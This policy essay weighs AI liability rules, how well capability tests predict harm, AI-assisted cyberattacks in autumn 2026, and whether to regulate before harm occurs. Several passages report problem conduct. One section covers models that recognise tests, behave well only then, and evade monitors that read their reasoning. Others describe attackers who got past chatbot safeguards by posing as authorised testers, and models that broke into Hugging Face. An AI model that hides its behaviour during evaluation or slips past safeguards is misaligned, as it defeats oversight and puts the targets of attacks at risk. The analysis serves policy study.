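
Anthropic says compliance should not give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Suppose a hospital sues a developer for $40 million, and the developer has published every report and passed every audit. With immunity, a judge would dismiss the case. With a presumption, the court would assume that the developer had acted properly unless the hospital proved otherwise. Under Anthropic's rule, the audits would be evidence of care, and a jury could weigh them against an engineer's email warning that the safeguards were failing.

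OpenAI says in its blueprint that liability law should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection. For example, Congress could shield developers that had followed all of CAISI's recommendations.

Khan criticises OpenAI for basing accountability on how severe the harm is. Most liability rules depend on how the defendant behaved, so a careless company owes compensation for a small injury as well as a large one. OpenAI proposes neither to abolish nor to preserve claims for smaller harms, but it would have Congress override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan adds that a workable rule must specify the standard of care, who may sue, and whether compliance is a complete defence or only evidence of care. Anthropic's proposal settles the last question, leaves the standard of care to existing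 law, and would also protect claims under state statutes and common law from being overridden by implication.

The state laws leave compensation to other legislation. New York's RAISE Act doesn't let victims sue over a violation of the act, but it preserves their existing claims. Under the act, a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. The smallest company that counts as a large developer earns $500 million a year, so a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of its annual revenue. Losing a $40 million lawsuit would cost it 40 times as much as that penalty.

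Winning that lawsuit would be difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence. The hospital would need records of what the gang asked the chatbot and how it replied. An incident report could help the hospital's lawyers find that evidence, but California and New York exempt these reports from public-records laws, and Anthropic proposes a similar federal exemption. Secrecy makes sense until the flaw described in a report is fixed, but a rule giving victims access to the relevant parts after that would make liability much more effective.

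Khan argues that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Defenders of liability can reply that it is also meant to prevent harm, since a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Liability also covers dangers that no regulator thought to test for. Both advantages weaken when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

In the earlier example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic, an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $500 million (0.001 × $500 billion). A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth the money to society, but a developer that considered only its own liability would not buy it.

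Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, because insurers would have their own reasons to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge careless companies more. However, insurers have no history of AI-caused pandemics to base a price on, and none could pay out $10 trillion. Insurance would work much better for the attack on the hospital, where the loss is small enough to pay and similar attacks are common enough for insurers to estimate the risk.

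## How well test results predict real harm

A capability threshold is useful only if the models that cross it are more dangerous in practice than those that don't. There have been no AI-assisted pandemics to check biology scores against, so researchers have run experiments on what people can do with a model's help. In cybersecurity, they can also study real attacks, and many more were available by autumn 2026.

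### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no experience worked without guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so participants could get more from them than an ordinary customer might.

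Participants received goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a kind used in gene therapy and was not dangerous.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

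The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks, including two outside the main sequence. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

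For the three-task sequence, the top of the range was 2.35, so the trial cannot rule out that AI would raise completion from 6.6% to about 15.5%, or nine more successful novices in every hundred. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is "significantly" helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and the trial does not establish whether an increase of that size would qualify.

Computer-based tests have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared the performance of novices who had AI with that of novices who had only the internet on benchmark questions and coding exercises.

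| Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: completed the three-task sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer: overall accuracy | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Computer: coding task with the largest gain (mean score) | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Computer: long written virology task (mean score) | 0.582 | 0.534 |

The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which overstates the gain. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect and much clearer than any found in the laboratory.

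Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Experts write most benchmark questions, and they can spot a wrong answer that a novice might follow. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

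A high biology score is therefore weak evidence that a model would let a beginner make a weapon. It is better evidence that the model would help a trained team, whose members can already do the laboratory work and may lack only knowledge. Companies use biology tests for both kinds of threshold, so a benchmark result could be better evidence about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons than about its threshold for known ones.

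The trial's other limitation is its age. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and the newest model they used, Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 is much more recent, but participants and graders estimated the time saved, without measuring it against a comparison group that worked without the model.

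Laboratory trials are too slow to guide decisions about individual releases. This one took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, and by then developers had replaced the models. An occasional trial could still show how to interpret the faster tests. If researchers repeated this one with 2026 models and found that completion had risen along with benchmark scores, regulators would have better grounds for using those scores as a threshold.

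### Benchmark scores and real work

Benchmark scores could also mislead outside biology. Two models could have the same average score on a set of benchmarks, yet average 80% and 60% when experts grade their work on real projects at a research company. The benchmarks might miss this difference, perhaps because their questions are short and the projects take days.

A legal threshold based on those benchmarks would treat the two models alike, even though one was much better at the work. The hand grades would not show which model was more dangerous either, unless the projects resembled the steps of an attack.

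Poor grades for both models would not be reassuring either. An employer needs reliably good work, but a hacker can repeat an attack many times and needs to succeed only once. Meta's scoring of hacking puzzles accounts for this by giving models ten attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would in ordinary use. That assumption fails if the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company with only three employees or a secret file left in an obvious place, and a model's training data may include descriptions of similar tests.

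Suppose a model sabotages its user's work in 10% of real situations where it has the opportunity, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators would see sabotage in only 2% of their tests (0.2 × 10%). If the next version recognised 95% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.5%. The developer might report a fourfold improvement in safety even though the model's behaviour towards real users had not changed.

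OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted at length in November, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to discover that it has recognised a test, so the model's true level of awareness could be higher than the measured one.

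A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some results more than others. A model that takes over a test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was simulated, but a model that fails may have lacked the skill or held back. In tests of conduct, good behaviour is the more suspect result, but bad behaviour can also mislead, because a model might attack a network more freely if it believes the network is simulated.

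Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. The comparison requires someone to monitor the model in use, which is impossible for most copies of an open-weight model.

### From Mythos Preview's scores to a restricted release

Hacking tests have an advantage over biology tests because evaluators can safely have the model carry out much of the harmful task itself. In AISI's test, for example, Claude Mythos Preview had to attack a simulated company, not just answer questions about network security, and it took over the company in three of ten attempts.

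Anthropic also had evidence from real software. By the time it announced Mythos Preview in April, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Finding flaws in widely used programs is much closer to actual harm than solving a puzzle with a hidden flag. It also gave Anthropic information that its capture-the-flag benchmarks no longer could, because the model had reached the top of them.

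Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* reported, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class widely. It intended to introduce some of the necessary safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need advanced cyber tools to defend themselves. Six months after the announcement, the scheme's partners began moving to the "Specialized Access" tier of Anthropic's new programme.

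The tests and the vulnerabilities were good evidence that Mythos Preview could do serious damage, but they could not show how many criminals would have used it or how quickly defenders would have responded. Because Anthropic restricted the model's release, nobody will find out now. If few attacks ever involve Mythos Preview, supporters of thresholds can say that the restriction worked, and sceptics can say that the danger was never great. The same difficulty arises whenever a warning leads people to take precautions.

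AISI expects that open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Earlier releases suggest that how long open models take to catch up depends on the task. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. On structured cyber tasks, the model was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were one to two months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that pattern holds, keeping a strong model off the market delays the spread of routine hacking skills by a few months at most, and of the hardest ones for longer.

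### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. For a while, the warning looked premature. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of 22 September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but there was no comparable rise in attacks. As of 3 November, experts had still seen no matching rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

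Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The statements may be compatible, since attacks could have risen more slowly than the number of newly discovered flaws. But anyone waiting for incident data would have learned of the rise about two months after it began.

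The FBI then warned on 5 December about campaigns that had been running since at least October. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), much of the warning concerned ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing network defences. An operator gives such a tool a goal, and the tool uses a language model to divide it into steps, runs hacking programs, reads the results and chooses what to do next, against many targets at once. Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release in July. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

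AISI published its results for Mythos Preview about five months before the rise that the NCSC describes. This timing doesn't show that the results predicted the rise, because the attackers seem to have relied mostly on other models. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission.

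More detailed reports name some of the models. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who was using DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia in July. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED article, *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found four groups that had used mostly versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, between May and August. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Vapor Panda combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) analyses logs from attackers' own computers, which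 were running applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

None of these cases clearly involves a model that a published threshold had flagged. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. DeepSeek was not among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared. OpenAI had rated some models High for cyber capability, but an attacker using Codex could have been running one of those or an older model. Even if a model had crossed a threshold, the protections this triggered might not have helped much. All four groups that CrowdStrike described got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy of DeepSeek.

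The attacks also depended on a different ability from the one that made Mythos Preview famous. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. In *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, Geller (2026) reports that two of CrowdStrike's four groups had only simple software for running their AI agents and still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to a larger campaign was the budget for tokens, not the engineering.

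A threshold for discovering unknown flaws would not have covered any of this. OpenAI's High threshold comes closer, because it covers models that remove the bottlenecks limiting the scale of cyberattacks. AISI's simulation of an undefended network was also a better guide than its puzzles. The NCSC found that the autumn's tools were noisy and easy to detect, so they presumably worked best against organisations that weren't monitoring their networks.

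Real attackers can also use far more tokens than evaluators do. In a single break-in, Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens, 14 times the limit in AISI's tests. The comparison is rough because agents reread much of the same text at each step. But Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit, so the test may underestimate what a well-funded group could do with the same model.

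### What incident records leave out

The autumn's warnings contain few numbers, although harm data may seem more solid than test scores because the harm has already happened. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI also announced no arrests and identified no culprits. America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not separate attempts from break-ins.

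An incident total can be much larger if it counts attempts rather than confirmed intrusions. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the group went on to work inside the networks of nine.

Under-reporting makes trends just as hard to interpret. Suppose hackers carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in each of two years. Victims notice and report 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second, after a publicity campaign. The official count would triple from 100 to 300 although the number of attacks had not changed. The count could also fall while the number of attacks stayed the same if attackers got better at avoiding detection, which the NCSC warns is possible with future tools.

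Known cases are not a representative sample either. CrowdStrike could study the four groups because all had left their AI systems openly accessible on the web. More careful groups would not have made that mistake, and they may use different models and methods.

A developer's own records have a similar bias. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. Skilled attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being monitored. A company that watches its customers closely and publishes what it finds will therefore appear in more incident reports than one that does neither. A law that tied duties to the number of reported incidents would penalise the more careful company.

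Investigators also have to determine what the AI contributed. They may be able to prove from a log that an attacker used Claude, but not that the attack would have failed without it. Hong and colleagues could answer that kind of question because they had a comparison group, which real incidents lack. Investigators can instead ask whether the attacker had managed similar break-ins before, or how long the work would have taken by hand. CrowdStrike made this kind of judgment about Vapor Panda. It thinks ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have manually, without changing the group's basic mission. That is a reasonable expert opinion, but a court deciding whether a developer should pay for the damage would probably want more evidence.

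With enough cases, incident data can still show things that tests cannot, including which models attackers prefer, which safeguards they get around and which kinds of organisation they damage. The data are most useful for frequent, moderately harmful events, such as fraud and ordinary break-ins, where next year's attacks will probably resemble this year's.

For rare catastrophes, a few years without harm are almost useless as evidence of safety. Suppose that capable AI models create a 10% chance of a deadly pandemic every year. There would still be a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing none in three years. Being 95% confident that the annual chance was below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and that assumes the danger stays the same. Developers replace their models every few months, so a safe year with the models of 2025 is weak evidence about those of 2027.

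The lack of disasters does not show whether safeguards work or developers have been lucky. Near misses would be more informative because there should be more of them. A DNA supplier that recorded every suspicious order, and whether the customer had used AI to design it, might collect dozens of cases long before anyone released a pathogen.

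## The case for acting before harm and the case for waiting

Past harm is a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes, and test scores are an imperfect guide to harm of any kind. Lawmakers who write rules now have to act on weak evidence, while those who wait are relying on better evidence arriving before a catastrophe.

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new and hard to control once it is widespread. In the argument about AI rules, those who favor waiting can cite the first difficulty, and those who favor acting early can cite the second.

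### The case for waiting

The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows which dangers will matter most or which safeguards will work against them.
2. Regulators know less about the technology than the companies they would regulate.
3. Rules cost money from the day they take effect, and legislators are slow to change them.
4. Lawmakers should therefore wait for better evidence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used much of this reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to explain why his company had previously asked for transparency rather than binding safety tests. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might eventually help someone make a biological weapon, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He cites the Collingridge dilemma and the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to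 make complicated trade-offs. A law written then might have created pointless work and missed the worst risks.

His best evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He says that when a company sets requirements for future models in advance, the ones that hardly matter can take up "95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. The 95% is probably a figure of speech, but Anthropic did downgrade its early threshold for models that could copy themselves.

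California's SB 1047 shows how quickly an early rule can go out of date. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used training compute to decide which models to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI released o1 that same month, a model that improves its answers by using more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding, yet the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

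In a July 2024 letter to a California legislator about a proposed AI bill, Anthropic (2024) objected to "pre-harm enforcement" and asked the state to drop its planned AI agency. Under Anthropic's proposal, each company would write and publish its own safety plan. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had carried out the attack. The state could still act early against an imminent catastrophic risk. The proposal would let the people who know most about the technology choose the safeguards. Anthropic added that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril". The public would also be at risk, without having had a say in the decision.

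Others objected to the bill's timing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called its requirements "premature" in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). In its 2026 white paper, Google asks how government can intervene "neither too soon nor too late". It leans towards waiting on everyday AI, which means accepting some uncertainty and avoiding rules that slow progress without solving real problems. But it wants a regulator for frontier models now.

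Companies hold most of the evidence, and regulators will still lack it in five years if nobody makes the companies share it. This information gap is a reason to adopt disclosure rules rather than to have no rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about the government's lack of technical expertise, but they think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

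Some opponents worry more about China. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American limits. This is a serious objection to a pause, because Chinese developers could carry on, but a much weaker one to making American companies protect their model weights, which would make the weights harder for China to steal.

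### The case for acting first

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Some harms are irreversible, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.
2. The institutions that could prevent or limit these harms take years to build.
3. Proof strong enough to convince everyone may arrive only with the harm itself.
4. Lawmakers should therefore impose some duties before anyone is harmed.

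A company can publish a model's weights after a delay, but it cannot recall them once they are public. This is a good reason for caution about open-weight releases even when the danger is uncertain. The reason is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, since the developer can withdraw it. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a drug that a better model would have helped to discover.

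The argument for building institutions before harm occurs is harder to answer. Anthropic's June framework says that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure "cannot be stood up in a crisis". Suppose an evaluation agency needs two years to hire specialists and set up secure computers. If Congress waited for a disaster before funding it, the agency would not do useful work until two years later. Even someone who thinks it is too early for detailed safety rules could support funding the agency now.

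None of this shows that any particular safeguard works, and a badly designed test would not be useful even if the danger were urgent. David Sacks, who thinks existing rules already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools, said at the same event as Guthrie that lawmakers must make sure "the 'something' that we do actually makes sense".

### Evidence before anyone is harmed

Newsom asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by academics, in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. It also supports using simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence.

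Harm from AI is harder to predict than the nuclear example suggests. Physicists have a well-tested theory of what a bomb will do, but no comparable theory converts a biology score into a number of deaths, and good scores did not translate into clear success for novices in the laboratory. The California report acknowledges that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Its example from the energy industry is a closer match, because ExxonMobil's researchers had to forecast a complicated system. Their projections of global warming proved 63% to 83% accurate, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

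The report's history of the internet illustrates the harm of acting late. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about weak security for years. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and the network's foundations became much harder to rebuild as businesses and the public joined.

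The report also cites the tobacco industry, but this example offers less support for acting before harm. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and people were already dying. The companies did wrong by hiding and disputing the evidence, so the example mainly supports disclosure and independent checks.

In all three cases the warnings proved right. To judge how often lawmakers should act on such warnings, one would also need to count the false alarms and the cost of the rules they led to. The California report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary and late ones impossible, and recommends policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting.

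### Comparing a safeguard's cost with the loss it averts

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. A safeguard is worth requiring in advance if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance of the harm in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the safeguard would avert, and C is the safeguard's yearly cost, including any delay to useful products. As an illustration, take a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss and a safeguard that averts 30% of it. The safeguard is worth 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.3 = $300 million a year, so it would be worth requiring at a cost of $200 million.

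The table shows how the value changes if the estimate of p is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The last column is for a rule that targets the wrong danger and averts only 3% of the loss. All the figures are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of the harm | Value if the safeguard averts 30% | Value if it averts 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $30 million | $3 million |
| 1% | $300 million | $30 million |
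| 10% | $3 billion | $300 million |

The well-aimed safeguard would not be worth its $200 million cost if the chance were 0.1%, but it would be well worth it if the chance were 10%. If lawmakers thought the three probabilities equally likely, the average would be 3.7% and the safeguard would be worth about $1.1 billion. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore not a reason to wait on its own, because the high estimate raises the average so much. But by the same reasoning, anyone could justify almost any rule by suggesting a high enough estimate. Lawmakers need a reason to take the 10% estimate seriously, and capability tests are one of the few things that could provide one.

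The better argument for waiting concerns r, the share of the expected loss that a rule averts. Suppose a rule written today would avert 10%, and one written a year from now, with better evidence, would avert 30%. With a 1% yearly chance of the harm, today's rule is worth $100 million a year and the later one $300 million. Over five years, before costs, an early rule that nobody can change is worth $500 million, waiting a year for the better rule is worth $1.2 billion, and starting now and switching after a year is worth $1.3 billion. Starting now and revising is therefore better than waiting, unless the early rule is hard to change or costs more than $100 million in its first year.

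A rule that takes effect only after the first catastrophe cannot prevent it. If a $100 billion catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss over ten years is $10 billion. Only about $440 million of that comes from second or later catastrophes, since most ten-year periods would have none and very few would have more than one. A safeguard that prevents 30% of losses would save an expected $3 billion if it applied from the start, but only about $130 million if it applied after the first catastrophe. The threat of liability could increase the savings under the later rule by making developers more careful beforehand.

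For common harms, the delay matters much less. If criminals commit the same fraud 1,000 times a year, the first case accounts for a tiny share of the losses, and lawmakers can learn from it in time to prevent most of the rest.

### Rules that tighten in stages

A staged design is meant to get the benefits of an early start without locking in a bad rule. Amodei's version began with transparency. Companies would disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and lawmakers would then use that information to write narrower, better-targeted laws.

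The first stage had hardly begun when he asked for the second. By June 2026 California's transparency law had been in force for about five months, and those in New York and Illinois will not take effect until January 2027. Anthropic itself discovered and announced the evidence he relied on most, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Disclosure changed the debate, but the new laws had little to do with it. They will matter more when a company would rather keep its results private.

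Amodei's account also omits a warning from a letter he signed to Newsom in August 2024, that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic wanted "harder incentives" as well, such as stronger liability for catastrophes. It suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and Amodei called for binding tests 22 months later. But Anthropic also expected that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, so by its own estimates the harm could have come before the rules.

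If-then commitments are another staged design, in which a company promises to take a specified step, such as pausing development, if a model shows a specified ability. The company therefore decides how to respond before anyone has a product launch to protect. Most companies' safety frameworks contain such promises.

OpenAI's promise faced a test in July 2026. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), safety experts said that the models that broke into Hugging Face may have reached a level at which OpenAI's policy required a temporary pause. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the policy after finding that its Astra system might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. The rewrite may have been sensible, but an if-then promise is much less reassuring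 when the company that made it decides whether a model has met the condition and can also change the response. A law could keep the same structure and give both decisions to someone else.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all want duties to tighten over time. Anthropic would let lawmakers begin with a "lighter-touch model" of enforcement, and would require more frequent risk reports if AI progress sped up. OpenAI would give CAISI new responsibilities gradually, as its staff and budget grew. Google would move from procedural to substantive audits once there were standards to audit against. These sequences are reasonable, but no company gives a date for the next stage or says what happens if it never comes.

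A modest first stage could easily end up being the only one. CSIS found that state bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed. A modest first stage is therefore the easiest to pass, and companies that already comply with it have little reason to press for a second. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz warns that "the initial offering risks being the best offer." He is particularly worried about combining a weak first stage with a ban on state laws covering the same risks, because the states could no longer tighten the rules and Congress might never return to the subject.

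Congress could reduce this risk by putting the later stages in the original law. For example, mandatory government tests could begin in 2029 unless the agency published reasons for a delay, and the federal law could override state rules only once those tests had started. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would suit the first stage. It would cover companies based partly on their yearly spending on AI research or compute, so lawmakers could start collecting evidence before they knew which abilities were dangerous.

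### What changed the companies' minds

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for binding national rules in 2026. The table compares these requests with Anthropic's position in 2024.

| Date | Company | What it asked for | Evidence or reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Anthropic | Published safety plans, and liability after a catastrophe | Nobody yet knew which safeguards worked best |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory government evaluations | Growing cyber and biological abilities, and early signs of AI speeding up AI research |
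| June 2026 | Anthropic | Mandatory tests and a power to block releases | Mythos Preview's cyber abilities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national rules, plus four California bills | A "recent jump in capabilities" |

In every row from 2026, the evidence concerns what models can do. Both companies asked for binding rules in June, without waiting for a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and British officials date the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The break-in probably influenced OpenAI's later proposals, such as Lehane's call for developers to notify organisations whose systems their models breach.

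The wider debate moved in a similar direction. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a "remarkable shift" to the announcement of Mythos in April, after which Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them more seriously. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) said that a stronger CAISI could shift policy towards "preventing harm before it occurs".

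Two companies with detailed knowledge of the technology, and a lot to lose from bad rules, thought that capability evidence was enough to justify regulation. That poses a problem for the view that only harm can justify it. But the companies' stated reasons may not be their only ones. Amodei noted that policymakers had become unusually open to action and that the public was turning against unregulated AI. Lehane warned about a patchwork of state laws. If the companies expected regulation anyway, they had good reason to help write it.

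By September, the chief executives were going further. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. This too was a forecast about capability. It will be hard to check, because "as little as six months" could still be right if nothing has happened by March 2027. *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes his three-step plan to pace development and allow more time to manage its risks.

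Amodei still favours waiting to adopt stricter controls, of the kind suited to nuclear materials, though he thinks AI may eventually need them. He also says that current policy efforts are at least a year behind the technology. If so, lawmakers should draft the stricter rules now and decide later whether to activate them, because rules drafted only once they are needed would also come too late.

### Commercial motives

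Every company in this debate stands to gain from some part of what it proposes.

When Anthropic called for a power to block dangerous models, Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is understandable, since a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. But Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview. Still, some of its proposals are convenient for Anthropic itself. In 2024 it asked California to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and its 2026 framework still allows 15 days, although New York and Illinois have chosen 72 hours.

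OpenAI would save money if one federal law replaced many state ones. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan observes that OpenAI's plan specifies how state law would be overridden in far more detail than it specifies the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. Mowshowitz welcomed the plan but wanted to see whether the political action committees that OpenAI supports would back it too.

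Google sells many everyday AI products, so it benefits from leaving those mainly to existing law. The frontier regulator it proposes would have industry representatives on its board and receive audit reports in confidence. Meta's 2025 threshold suited its practice of giving away its models' weights, because a model was less likely to count as critical if attackers could use another one instead. NVIDIA sells the chips that developers use to train models and would probably lose sales in a long pause.

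Opponents of regulation have interests as well. Sacks is a technology investor, and the Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that would have to comply. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants those responsible for attacks by AI agents to be held accountable. His company suffered such an attack, and it mostly hosts models built by others.

Commercial interest and public safety can still coincide. If a careful developer is losing customers to a careless one, a rule that binds them both would benefit the careful developer and the public. Clauses that help the company without making anyone safer deserve the most suspicion. One is OpenAI's clause allowing a model to be released if CAISI misses its deadline. Another is Google's limit on which documents auditors may see, at least where secrecy isn't needed to protect the model. Anthropic's October draft bill would have required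 a court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but not how leaving it on the market might harm the public.
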